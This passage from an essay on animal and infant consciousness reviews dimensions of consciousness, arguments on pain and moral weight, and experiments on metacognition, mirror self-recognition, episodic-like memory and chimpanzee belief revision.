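It is especially unclear whether a bird's consciousness is unified, because birds lack the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres joining the two halves of a mammal's cortex. When experimenters train a pigeon to respond to an object it sees with one eye, the training transfers to the other eye if the object is in the lower front part of the pigeon's view, where it aims its pecks. If the object is elsewhere in view, the training transfers in almost no pigeons. Birch and colleagues ask whether a bird could be two conscious subjects working closely together, but they say current evidence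 cannot settle this.

### A human, a crow and an octopus

The evidence that Birch and colleagues review allows a rough comparison. It covers several members of the crow family and both cuttlefish and octopuses, and nobody has tested any one species on every dimension.

| Dimension | Humans | Crows and their relatives | Octopuses and cuttlefish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | Colour vision, but normally no ultraviolet | Colour and ultraviolet vision, and excellent detection of motion | Colour-blind, but sensitive to polarised light; their suckers probably taste what they touch |
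| Evaluative richness | Constant evaluation of small changes in the body and surroundings | Play; ravens become more pessimistic after seeing another raven in a bad state | Octopuses play with floating bottles; their nerves register injury |
| Unity | Normally one point of view | No corpus callosum, and some tasks favour one eye or foot | Arms partly independent of the brain, though cuttlefish combine both eyes to judge depth |
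| Temporality | Can relive past events and imagine future ones | Jays store food in a room where they expect no breakfast | Cuttlefish eat less crab if they expect shrimp later |
| Selfhood | Aware of themselves as having experiences | Magpies have reportedly passed the mirror test | No compelling evidence of self-recognition |

No ranking of humans, crows and octopuses holds on every dimension of consciousness. Humans probably rank above crows, and crows above octopuses, in unity and selfhood. But a crow can see ultraviolet light, which people normally cannot, and an octopus can probably taste a crab by touching it.

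Anyone who wants a single ranking therefore has to decide how much each dimension counts. In an invented example, a human scores 5 for selfhood and 2 for taste by touch, while an octopus scores 2 and 5. If selfhood has weight *w* and taste by touch has weight 1 − *w*, the human's total is 2 + 3*w* and the octopus's is 5 − 3*w*. The human ranks higher only if *w* is more than one half, and no experiment on either animal can determine the weight.

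A defender of the single scale could reply that humans rank lower only on a few special senses. If the other dimensions rise together, an average might be a useful summary, much as a general intelligence score summarises many tests. Birch and colleagues accept that some dimensions, such as temporality and selfhood, may be correlated. Those two would still be different, because an animal could have a continuous stream of experience without any idea of itself as the one having it.

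Researchers don't have enough evidence to show how closely the dimensions are related. They have no numerical measure for all five, and Birch and colleagues describe their chart of elephants, corvids and cephalopods as conjecture. A later paper, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, applies the same framework to the question of what it is like to be a corvid and presents its answer as speculative.

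Even without a single scale of consciousness, humans still differ from other animals. Birch and colleagues say that humans have the highest grade of selfhood and that there is very little evidence of it in other animals. Language, a self-referring loop or intelligence would have to explain that grade of selfhood, which an animal can lack without being less conscious in any other way.

### Whether there are two types of consciousness

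One could also rank creatures by treating phenomenal consciousness as a lower type that many animals have, and access consciousness as a higher type. Block did not use his distinction this way, since he thought dogs had both. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose that the two are each necessary for consciousness, rather than separate types of it.

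According to Mudrik and colleagues, for processing to be conscious, the brain must organise information so that it could feel like something, and the information must also be able to influence other systems in the brain. If either condition is not met, the processing is unconscious. In Block's example of the pneumatic drill, they would say that the person was not conscious of the sound until noon if no other system in the brain had access to it before then. Block's imagined blindsight patient would have access to a line on the blind side but no consciousness of it.

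The proposal could make rival theories complementary. Integrated information theory would explain what gives an experience its particular character, and global workspace theory would explain how the brain gains access to it. Mudrik and colleagues compare this with two theories of colour vision. Scientists once treated them as competitors, but both were right because they described different stages of the same process.

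Ian Phillips (*In defense of a distinction*, 2026) objects that this settles the dispute by definition. He points out that Block could also talk about conditions and still claim that a state can meet one without the other. Requiring access in the definition does not disprove Block's view that experience can occur without it. Phillips also notes that Block meant only that an experience might not be access conscious, and never needed the extreme claim that it could lack any possible influence on behaviour.

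Phillips's objection is convincing, because agreeing on how to use a word would not show whether the person heard the drill before noon. But neither side's position supports a scale from feeling up to access on which humans rank above dogs. If Mudrik and colleagues are right, any animal that feels pain has some access to it. This access can be minimal and does not require language, so it would not separate humans from dogs. If Block is right, dogs still have both feeling and access.

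The proposal allows for differences of degree, and Dennett thought there were no other differences. In a reply to Block that Mudrik and colleagues quote, he argued that all varieties of consciousness differ in "richness of content and degree of influence". Even these are two separate scales, since one creature could have very detailed experiences that affected little of what it did, while another had simple experiences that affected almost everything.

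### From self-awareness to moral weight

Some people think a human's toothache matters more than a dog's because humans are more self-aware. The philosopher Michael Huemer set out an argument of this kind in an exchange published by Econlib (2016):

1. Consciousness, or self-awareness, comes in degrees.
2. The more conscious a pain is, the worse it is.
3. Less intelligent creatures are generally less conscious.

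If all three premises are true, a pain will usually be less bad for a less intelligent creature. Huemer offered this argument as a more plausible alternative to the claim that intelligence itself makes pain worse. He found the second premise intuitive, because a pain becomes less bad when people turn their attention away from it. He considered the other two reasonable but not obviously correct.

The argument uses "conscious" in two senses. Huemer's example shows that attention affects pain, but the first premise is about self-awareness. A dog can attend closely to a sore tooth without reflecting on itself, and may find it harder than a person does to think about something else. The third premise also needs a general scale of consciousness, which Bayne, Hohwy and Owen give good reasons to doubt. On the five dimensions, an animal could be low in selfhood and still have strong feelings. Even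 evaluative richness concerns how finely feelings vary, which may have little to do with how bad the worst ones are.

Self-awareness can add to suffering. An adult may dread the dentist for a week and feel ashamed of having put off the appointment. But the adult also knows that the drilling will stop in ten minutes and that it will help, while a dog at the vet doesn't know either of these things about its treatment. Reflection may therefore increase human suffering in some cases and reduce it in others.

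The philosopher Kammerer argues that phenomenal consciousness probably has no special role in deciding whose interests count. If he is right, even a reliable ranking of species by how richly they feel would not settle how much weight to give their interests.

### Dawkins on pain and learning

In a 2011 essay for Boing Boing, Richard Dawkins suggested that less intelligent species might even feel more pain than cleverer ones. He saw no reason to believe the common assumption that cleverer species can suffer more. Pain seemed to him a primal sensation, like seeing colour, that requires no intellect.

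Dawkins argued that pain warns an animal not to repeat something that harmed it. A clever animal can often work out what to avoid, so mild pain may be enough, whereas a less intelligent one might need a "massive wallop of pain". He concluded that there is no general reason to think animals feel pain less acutely than people do. He wanted society to treat branding cattle, castrating animals without anaesthetic and bullfighting as morally equivalent to doing the same things to humans.

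He gave no data for the suggestion, and learning does not have to depend on the strength of pain. Evolution could instead have made a simple animal learn more from each mild pain. Another of his ideas implies the opposite, that a more intelligent animal might need stronger pain. He suggested that pain has to hurt so much because a brain with conflicting urges might otherwise ignore the warning, and a more intelligent animal can think of more reasons to ignore it.

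Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, explain intense pain differently. Too much pain often harms an animal far less than too little, just as a false alarm from a smoke detector does less harm than a missed fire. This explanation has better support than Dawkins's suggestion, because people who lack normal pain show how dangerous its absence is. But it could apply to clever and simple animals alike, so it gives no reason to expect either to suffer more.

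A comment on *Might intense agony be widespread* argues that an animal that thrashes about may be in far more pain than usual but still in less pain than an injured human. Behaviour can show that a pain is near the top of an animal's own range, but not how that range compares with a person's.

*But can they suffer?*, Understanding Animal Research's reply to Dawkins, accepts that other organisms may feel pain but rejects his view that their pain is morally equivalent to human pain. These claims are compatible, because someone can think that human suffering counts for more without thinking that it hurts more, though they then need another reason to give it more weight.

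### Finlay on pain as a request for help

The psychologist Barbara Finlay thinks humans may feel more pain, for social reasons. In *The pain of altruism*, Finlay and Syal (2014) propose that many events hurt humans but not their close primate relatives. Early humans who felt pain strongly and asked for help would have survived more often than those who felt little or kept quiet. Over many generations, both the pain and its expression would have increased.

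Childbirth is the main example. Segelken (2015), in *Uniquely human 'pain of altruism' recruits help in childbirth*, describes severe labour pain and the long recovery as burdens that, on this theory, brought mothers help. In *The neuroscience of vision and pain* (2019), Finlay adds that labour pain does not come from tissue damage but signals that damage or death may follow. She also suggests that a similar process may have affected pets and other domesticated animals. If so, a dog's toothache might hurt more than a wolf's. Finlay does not deny that other animals feel pain.

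Films of great apes in labour provide some support for ranking humans higher. According to CARTA's *Pain During Childbirth*, the apes grimace little and seldom cry out unless something goes wrong. But the same page attributes the difference mostly to the human baby's harder passage through the birth canal. An ape may also be in pain and stay quiet, perhaps because a cry could attract predators.

Recent work on other mammals could help distinguish between these explanations. Nautilus' *Other Animals Share Human Mothers’ Pain* (2026) describes a paper that disputes that human births are uniquely hard. Science Friday's *Some primates undergo even more extreme childbirth than humans* (2026) reports that some small primates have babies whose heads are nearly twice the size of the mother's pelvic area. If the mechanics of birth explain labour pain, these mothers should show severe distress. If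 Finlay is right, they should show much less distress than human mothers, unless others of their species help them give birth.

The historical part of Finlay's theory is harder to test. In *Symposia Abstracts*, the psychologist Amanda Williams says that researchers know almost nothing about pain during human evolution. Some human ancestors survived major injuries, so others probably helped them, but a healed bone cannot show how much the injury hurt or whether the pain was why others helped.

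West (2019), in *Is pain just a signal to enlist altruists?*, argues that if Finlay is right, living species that are not social should feel less pain than social ones. Experimenters could give injured animals of a social and a solitary species a choice between food and a painkiller, testing each animal alone so that it had nobody to signal to. If the social animals gave up more food for the painkiller, that would support Finlay's view, but only if both species valued the food equally.

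## Whether animals without language reflect on their own minds

When a dog with a sore tooth refuses hard biscuits, it probably feels pain, but it can refuse them without knowing that it is in pain. If any animal without language does know such things about its own mind, then reflection does not require language.

Animals without language cannot report what they think about their own thoughts, so experimenters look for behaviour that knowing their own minds would improve. A student may skip an exam question after searching their memory and finding nothing, and an animal might likewise avoid a test it expects to fail. But the student may also skip the question because it is about algebra, which they usually get wrong. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, points out that other people can judge which questions the student will find hard about as well as the student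 can, but only the student can tell whether an answer has come to mind. An experiment can therefore test for reflection only if the animal cannot succeed just by learning which kinds of question are hard.

### A dolphin that could avoid difficult tones

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first study of this kind in 1995, with a single bottlenosed dolphin. The dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if it was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower (1,200 to 2,099 hertz). It made more mistakes as the lower tones got closer to 2,100 hertz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current tone with an easy one. The dolphin often pressed this paddle after tones near 2,100 hertz but seldom after low tones, and human listeners did nearly the same.

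Hampton describes three ways the dolphin could have done this without examining its own uncertainty. It had often gone unrewarded after tones just below 2,100 hertz, so it may have learned to avoid those tones. It also wavered between the paddles when a tone was difficult, and may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it wavered. Or, since all three paddles were available at once, it may have pressed the third because it had no strong urge to press either of the others.

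Testing the dolphin on a new range of tones would have helped to assess the first explanation. If the dolphin had learned a general response to uncertainty, it should have used the third paddle correctly as soon as it had to tell 3,100 hertz from slightly lower tones.

### A memory test that monkeys could decline

Hampton's own experiment, published in 2001, removed most of these alternatives. Two rhesus monkeys worked at a touchscreen, and a typical trial went like this:

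1. The monkey saw a picture and touched it.
2. The screen went blank, long enough for the monkey to forget the picture on some trials.
3. Two symbols appeared. One led to a memory test, and the other let the monkey skip it.
4. If the monkey took the test, it had to find the picture among four. A correct choice earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Skipping the test always earned an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less.

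On other trials only the test symbol appeared, so the monkey had to take the test. These forced trials show how well it does without a choice. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 percent of trials and guesses on the rest. Its forced score will be 60 percent plus a quarter of 40 percent, or 70 percent. If it skips tests at random, it will also score 70 percent on the tests it accepts. If it skips exactly the tests on which it has forgotten the picture, it will score 100 percent. The actual results were less clear-cut, but both monkeys did better on tests they had accepted than on forced ones.

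Hampton then manipulated the monkeys' memories. On some trials he showed no picture in the first step, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test that followed. They also declined more often after longer delays. The pictures changed every day, so the monkeys could not have learned to avoid particular ones. And because they chose whether to take the test before seeing the four pictures, they could not have based that choice on noticing themselves waver between the pictures or on feeling only a weak urge to touch one.

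The monkeys might have declined tests because they noticed they were drowsy, but this would explain the trials without a picture only if the missing picture made them drowsy. Hampton tentatively concluded that the monkeys were probably examining their memories, though he did not assume that they examined them closely. They may have recalled seeing the picture, judged how vivid their image of it was, or had only a signal that some memory was present, without being aware of what the memory was.

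### Bets on new tasks

If an animal can judge its own answers, it should be able to do so on a new task. *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006) describes experiments in which rhesus monkeys answered a question and then placed a bet before finding out whether they were right. They first learned to bet on perceptual judgments, such as which of nine lines was longest. Later they had to pick out the one picture among nine that they had seen shortly before. The monkeys bet for tokens, which they could exchange for food. A high bet won three tokens after a correct answer and lost three after a wrong one, while a low bet always won one.

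If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, a high bet earns 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3 tokens on average. That is more than one token only if *p* is above two thirds, so a monkey should bet high only when it is fairly sure. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after wrong ones. They still did so when the task changed from lines to remembered pictures, so they had not simply learned which lines were difficult.

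A simple rule could still explain the transfer. As Hampton notes, the monkeys took longer over answers that turned out to be wrong, and they placed smaller bets after slow answers. The rule "bet low after a slow answer" works for both lines and pictures. A monkey that followed it would be using its own behaviour as a clue, as people sometimes do, but would not need to look inward.

*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* describes a way to limit what an animal can learn from rewards. The researchers moved humans and monkeys between quite different tasks and gave them feedback only after a whole block of trials, with the results rearranged. This makes it hard for an animal to learn that a particular display leads to failure.

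Other experiments need little or no training. In the tubes task, an experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The animal may bend down and look through the tubes before it chooses. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans look more often when they have not seen where the food went. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* tested 120 monkeys on a single decision each, so they could not learn from earlier trials. Monkeys that had watched the experimenter hide the food tended to search the right place, while those that had not tended to peer into a central spot where they could see both hiding places.

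*Language-Trained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Name What They Have Seen* describes a similar result with three chimpanzees that had learned symbols for foods. They were more likely to name a hidden food at once if they knew what it was, and to visit the container first if they could not know. According to virgil (2006), in *Are animals self-aware?*, dogs did not seek information this way in Josep Call's experiments. The dog with the toothache may therefore know less about its own ignorance than a chimpanzee does, although dogs might do better in a task that relied on smell.

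### Risk and questions without self-awareness

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that these animals make flexible decisions, but denies that they are thinking about their own minds. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) explain the decisions by first-order thoughts, such as "the left-hand line is longer", rather than thoughts such as "I am uncertain which line is longer". On their account, a monkey facing two nearly equal lines expects that either choice may end in a boring wait without food, so it skips the trial because that looks better. The monkey has to be uncertain to do this, but it doesn't have to know that it is uncertain.

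They explain Hampton's experiment in the same way. A monkey that remembers the picture expects to find it and win a peanut, while one that has forgotten it doesn't expect to and prefers the pellet. This choice depends on whether the monkey remembers the picture, but doesn't require it to think about its memory. Similarly, a monkey that looks into a tube may be curious about where the food is. It is curious because it doesn't know, but its curiosity is about the food rather than its own ignorance. Pigeons will accept a smaller reward to find out early whether food is coming, and few people take that as evidence that pigeons reflect on their ignorance.

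People who do the same tasks say they skipped a trial because they knew they were unsure. Carruthers and Williams consider this weak evidence about monkeys, because people are often wrong about the causes of their own actions. They also cite a study by Toby Nicholson and colleagues, in which adults with and without autism did a skipping task like the monkeys' and another task in which they reported how confident they were. Scores on the two tasks were almost unrelated. The autistic adults did as well as the others at skipping but worse at judging their confidence. This suggests that skipping difficult trials and reporting confidence depend on different abilities, so a monkey could have the first without the second.

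Several results fit this explanation badly. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is prior*, objected that Carruthers relied on the oldest experiments. They cited later work in which monkeys responded to uncertainty even though neither the display nor the pattern of rewards could have guided them. This is strong evidence against the view that the monkeys only learned which displays to avoid, but it is weaker evidence against Carruthers's account, because a monkey can judge that a choice is risky without having failed at that exact choice before.

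The capuchin monkeys in another experiment looked like a bigger problem. They easily learned to give a separate response to displays of middling density, but almost never used the response that let them skip difficult trials, even though their past rewards gave them reason to. Couchman and colleagues inferred that skipping trials requires something beyond first-order thought. Carruthers suggested instead that capuchins are simply less bothered by risk. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so guessing carries little risk. When experimenters raised the number of options to six, a guess was right only about a sixth of the time, and the capuchins began to skip difficult trials. This result supports the risk explanation. But capuchins also often fail to look into tubes when they should, and Carruthers and Williams attribute this to a hasty "cognitive style", which could explain almost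 any failure.

Evidence from the brain is harder for Carruthers and Williams to explain. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews studies of monkeys with an impairment in part of the prefrontal cortex. These monkeys' judgments about their own memory or perception no longer matched the memory or perception itself, so they behaved as if they did not know things they did know. Carruthers and Williams say that having a memory is just a matter of acting differently when one has it. But if a monkey can have a memory and misjudge it, something else must assess the memory before the monkey acts. They could reply that the impaired area estimates risk, which would let them keep the word "first-order". But the risk would be that the monkey's own answer was wrong, and to estimate that, the brain would need some signal of how good its memory was.

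Such a signal does not necessarily amount to self-awareness. Couchman and colleagues argued that Carruthers had himself proposed a mechanism of this kind, which detects when two plans are nearly equal in strength and makes the animal gather more information. Carruthers and Williams answer that one process can control another without being about it. For example, attention controls what an animal sees but isn't a thought about seeing.

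Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their mental processes, but whether capuchins can is still unclear. That seems right, but it does not follow that a monkey ever thinks "I have forgotten".

### Mirrors, from chimpanzees to fish

The mirror test seems to address the "I" in that thought more directly. The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced it in 1970 in *Chimpanzees: Self-Recognition*. He put a mirror in front of four young chimpanzees for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but within a few days they used it to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see and to pick food from their teeth.

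Gallup then marked the chimpanzees' heads under anaesthetic, with a dye they could neither feel nor smell. After they woke, they hardly touched the marks until he brought back the mirror, and then they touched them many times. Marked chimpanzees that had never used a mirror before did not do this, and macaques went on treating the reflection as a stranger. Gallup concluded that chimpanzees have a concept of self and that monkeys may not.

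Results from other species are less consistent. Helmut Prior and colleagues (2008) found that two of five magpies passed, but Manuel Soler and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and found no evidence of self-recognition. One of three Asian elephants touched a mark on its head in 2006. Liangtang Chang and colleagues (2015) trained rhesus monkeys to touch a spot of light on their faces while looking in a mirror, at first using a laser that slightly irritated the skin. Five of the seven trained monkeys then touched marks they could not feel and used the mirror to inspect themselves. Either the training gave the monkeys a concept of self, or they already knew enough about their bodies but had to learn how mirrors work. The second explanation seems more likely, and if it is right, failing the test is only weak evidence that an animal lacks a concept of self.

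The most surprising results come from the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Masanori Kohda and colleagues (2019) injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where a fish could see it only in a mirror. Fish can't touch a mark with a hand, so the researchers watched for throat-scraping, which is how wrasse try to remove parasites. Three of four fish scraped their throats after looking in the mirror. They didn't when the mark was transparent or there was no mirror.

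Critics, including Gallup, suspected that the fish felt the injection, or that the sight of something like a parasite set off scraping whether or not the fish recognised itself. In 2022, Kohda's team reported these further tests:

- All 14 new fish with brown marks scraped their throats, but only when there was a mirror.
- Blue and green marks, which do not look like parasites, had no such effect.
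- Fish that saw another wrasse with a brown mark did not scrape.
- A deeper injection made fish scrape even without a mirror.

Fish that saw a marked companion did not scrape themselves, which is the best evidence against the idea that any parasite-like spot sets off scraping. The deeper injections slightly support the critics because they show that a mark can irritate. A shallow mark might irritate too little to cause scraping by itself but still make scraping more likely when the fish also sees the mark in a mirror.

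In 2023 Kohda and colleagues replaced the mirror with photographs. Wrasse that had used a mirror attacked pictures of strangers but not pictures of themselves, and they treated a picture of their own face on a stranger's body as a picture of themselves. Six of eight scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a mark on the throat, but not after seeing a familiar fish with the same mark. A photograph does not move when the fish moves, so the fish must have remembered its own appearance. The team suggested that the fish has a mental image of its own face, as people do.

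The primatologist Frans de Waal responded to the first wrasse study by rejecting the idea that animals either have self-awareness or lack it. He thought species probably differ by many small steps, with fish somewhere below apes. The later tests with photographs make it hard to deny that wrasse connect an image with their own bodies. But a fish that takes the throat in a picture to be its own is representing a body part, much as Churchland's monkey represents itself as grooming. Neither the fish nor a chimpanzee that wipes dye off its eyebrow has shown that it knows anything about its own mind. The wrasse results therefore give more reason to doubt Gallup's original inference than to credit fish with such knowledge.

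The mirror test also favors animals that rely on sight. Alexandra Horowitz (2017) gave dogs canisters of their own urine, and they sniffed longer when she had added another smell. They apparently noticed that their own scent had changed. Like the mirror test, this experiment concerns an animal's knowledge of what its body is normally like.

### Jays that know how long ago they hid their food

A concept of self may also include a past. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) studied western scrub jays, which hide food and retrieve it later. The birds hid peanuts and wax-moth larvae in trays of sand. They prefer larvae, but larvae rot. Birds that had learned this searched mainly where they had hidden larvae after four hours, and mainly where they had hidden peanuts after 124 hours. The researchers had emptied the trays and changed the sand, so smell could not have guided the birds. Another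 group, which had found the larvae fresh however long they waited, still searched for larvae after 124 hours.

The jays therefore remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory. Human episodic memory includes a sense of reliving the event, and the way a jay searches cannot show whether it has that sense.

Hampton, Hampstead and Murray (2005), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) demonstrate robust memory for what and where*, adapted the jay experiment for monkeys. The monkeys found a better and a worse food in a large room and returned later. They remembered which food was where, but showed no memory of when they had found it. Monkeys can therefore be good at judging their own memories but bad at dating them. If self-reflection and memory for one's past both followed from general intelligence, monkeys should not be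 worse than jays at remembering when they found food, though the difference may reflect a jay's daily need to track hidden food.

The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the concept of episodic memory, denied that any animal has it. He thought animals learn, think and know what happens in their world, but do not mentally travel back to events they have lived through. According to virgil, he also thought children develop this ability gradually from about the age of four, and that language greatly helps them.

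Bennett Schwartz looked for a simple form of episodic memory in a gorilla called King. King watched an unusual event, such as a familiar person stealing a phone, and fifteen minutes later had to pick a photograph of it from three. He chose correctly more often than expected by chance. Schwartz claimed only that King had the "rudiments" of such memory. The task requires memory of something that happened once, but King could have chosen the photograph that looked familiar without thinking of himself as having been there.

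Schwartz raised a similar objection to an experiment in which a chimpanzee led caregivers to food that it had seen someone hide the day before. The chimpanzee may have known where the food was without recalling how it found out, much as people know where their keys are. Similarly, a jay could simply know that there are larvae by the rock and that they are no longer good. Or its memory of hiding food may weaken with time, and it may have learned to look for peanuts when that memory is faint. Even if jays do relive hiding their food, remembering an event falls short of thinking about their own thoughts.

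### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Bermúdez sets a stricter test, holding that only a creature with language can consider whether one of its own beliefs is mistaken. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda come closer to doing this than any animal in the experiments above.

A researcher hid food in one of two boxes, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose. The chimpanzee then received a clue favouring the other box and chose again. One clue was always stronger than the other. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) explains that in the first experiment, the strong clue was a view of the food through a glass pane and the weak one was a rattle when the researcher shook the box. In the second, the rattle was the strong clue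 and traces of food behind the box were the weak one.

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary, reports that 15 chimpanzees took part in these two experiments. In both experiments, the chimpanzees changed their choice much more often when the weak clue came first. They did not just follow the latest clue or stick to their first choice. On some trials, the researchers gave only one clue and one choice, and the chimpanzee kept whatever was in the box, so it could not treat the first choice as practice.

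This still requires only beliefs of different strengths. A more demanding experiment gave 22 chimpanzees a reason to distrust the first clue but no new evidence for the other box. Philosophers call such a reason an undermining defeater.

| First clue | What undermined it | What left it intact |
|---|---|---|
| The chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass | A screen with a picture of an apple glued to it | A clear screen |
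| The chimpanzee heard a rattle | A stone from the box | A leaf from the box |

The chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the researcher undermined the clue, and the effect was about the same for sights as for sounds. The leaf is an important control because, like the stone, it is not food. A chimpanzee that lost interest whenever something inedible came out would also have switched after the leaf. The chimpanzees seem to have used the fact that the stone, unlike the leaf, could have made the rattling noise.

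Hanna Schleihauf, one of the researchers, told ScienceAlert that reflecting on reasons means "you're really aware why you hold certain beliefs", and that the result is evidence that chimpanzees do this. Her colleague Jan Engelmann said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection.

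However, a first-order explanation is available. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either box, and a rattle is four times as likely if the food is in the first. The rattle makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the first box. A faint clue for the second box then halves the odds to 2 to 1. If a stone turns up that would have rattled anyway, the rattle no longer counts as evidence, and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the second box. Every step is about boxes, stones and noises, so a chimpanzee could roughly follow the reasoning without thinking about its own beliefs. Bermúdez already allows that animals can reason about causes in a simple way, so he could describe the result like this.

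Even on that explanation, the chimpanzee has to remember the rattle separately from the conclusion it drew. An animal that remembered only "the food is in the first box" would have no reason to treat a stone differently from a leaf. Chimpanzees therefore seem to remember the evidence for their choices. This ability goes well beyond Carruthers's estimate of risk, and a creature would need it before it could criticise its own beliefs.

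An earlier study, *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, found that apes looked for more information when new evidence conflicted with equally strong old evidence. They first checked the place their earlier belief favoured. The researchers took this to mean that the apes knew what they had believed and recognised that either that belief or the new evidence could be wrong. The apes could also have looked again out of curiosity about where the food was, but curiosity less easily explains why they checked the earlier location first.

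Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees swap their chosen cup for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted the swap more often when they had not seen where the food went. The title is slightly misleading, because a chimpanzee can expect its cup to be empty without having the concept of a guess. Carruthers's explanation easily accounts for this result.

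The 2026 conference summary also describes a social experiment. After a chimpanzee chose a box, a competitor chose the other one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had any evidence, even when it could not see that evidence. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. This suggests that they take account of what another individual has been able to find out. The effect was weak, though. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, so the experiment needs repeating.

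Dogs and pigs have not done as well with defeaters. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) showed 39 dogs and 21 pigs two people, one who reliably indicated where a reward was and one who did not. The animals did not respond selectively to unreliability. They had to keep track of two people and when each had changed their behaviour, so the task may have been too difficult for reasons that have little to do with reflection.

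The psychologist Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the chimpanzee study, told Scientific American that chimpanzees do reflect, but that without language it is unclear how they represent what they reflect on. They may think mainly in pictures. Bermúdez had argued that pictures cannot display the structure of a thought. If further experiments show that chimpanzees are examining their beliefs and not just the boxes, Bermúdez will have to explain how they do so without language.

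### Experience, monitoring and a concept of self

The evidence that some animals have experiences is stronger than the evidence that they reflect on them. In 2021, Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues used a task in which conscious and unconscious perception make people behave in opposite ways. A cue appears on one side of a screen, and the target then appears on the other. People who see the cue learn to look away from it and find the target faster. If the cue appears too briefly for them to notice, it still draws their eyes to the wrong side, and they are slower. The study found the same reversal in rhesus monkeys. *Evidence that monkeys have conscious awareness of self* (Bownds, 2021) reproduces its abstract.

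This is better evidence than correct performance alone, because the brief cue also affected the monkeys, but in the way an unnoticed cue affects people. Someone could object that a longer cue gives any brain more time to apply a rule. The title of Bownds's post overstates the finding, because the monkeys showed awareness of a cue, not of themselves.

Two public declarations also concern experience, and neither claims that animals think about their own minds. In July 2012 a group of neuroscientists signed the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, which stated that all mammals and birds, and many other creatures, including octopuses, share with humans the brain structures that generate consciousness. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of April 2024 said there was strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of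 it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It added that people should consider this possibility when their decisions affect an animal. The declarations show how far scientific opinion has moved, but they report no new experiments.

Higher-order theories make experience and reflection harder to separate. If monkeys only estimate risk when they skip tests, then on these theories their success is no evidence that they feel anything.

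The philosopher Joëlle Proust holds the intermediate view that an animal can monitor its thinking without representing it as thinking. Proust (2019) argues that a creature needs concepts such as knowledge and belief to know that it knows something. A feeling of confidence or doubt requires no such concepts, but it can still guide what an animal does next. This account fits the monkeys well. A monkey may skip the test because of a feeling like the one people have when they can't recall a name, without being able to understand that the feeling is about its memory. Hampton (2019) goes a little further and holds that some of the monkeys' metacognition does seem to rest on introspection.

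The best evidence that any animal has a concept of its own mental states may come from how apes understand others. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) gave great apes experience with one of two new barriers, which looked the same from a distance, but up close one was see-through and the other opaque. The apes then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. Apes that had found the barrier opaque looked towards where the person would wrongly expect the object to be, while apes that had found it see-through did not. They had apparently used their own experience of seeing or not seeing through the barrier to predict what the person would do. Carruthers could say that they had only learned which barriers block a line of sight. But if the apes apply the same idea of seeing to themselves and to others, they have part of what they would need to think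 "I saw that", even without a word for seeing.

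## Whether consciousness grows with language in children

Apes never acquire a full human language, so experiments on them cannot show how acquiring one changes a mind. Children also begin without words, but by age four most can talk about their pains, plans and mistakes. If language produces awareness of one's own mind, that awareness should appear only after children learn the words it depends on.

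### Before the first words

Until the 1980s, many doctors thought newborns reacted to injury only by reflex, and surgeons operated on some of them without anaesthetic. Passos-Ferreira (2026) reports in *Infant Consciousness* that evidence from behaviour and the brain has since convinced many experts that newborns feel pain. But a baby's cry could be either a reflex or a response to felt pain, so researchers have looked in babies for brain activity that accompanies conscious perception in adults.

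One such sign appears when adults are shown a picture so briefly that they sometimes miss it. About 300 milliseconds later, their brains produce a slow wave that grows sharply once the picture is on screen long enough for them to report seeing it. In *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants* (2013), Sid Kouider and colleagues looked for this wave in 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months as they watched briefly shown faces. All three age groups had a late wave with a similar threshold. The wave was weak and started after about 900 milliseconds in the 5-month-olds, but was stronger and started after about 750 milliseconds in the older infants.

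The wave therefore appears months before a child's first word. However, Science News' *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies’ brains* reports that some researchers doubt the wave reflects conscious experience. Researchers can link it to experience in adults because adults say what they saw, but nobody can check that link in a five-month-old. The result is good evidence that infants process pictures much as adults do, but weaker evidence that they experience them.

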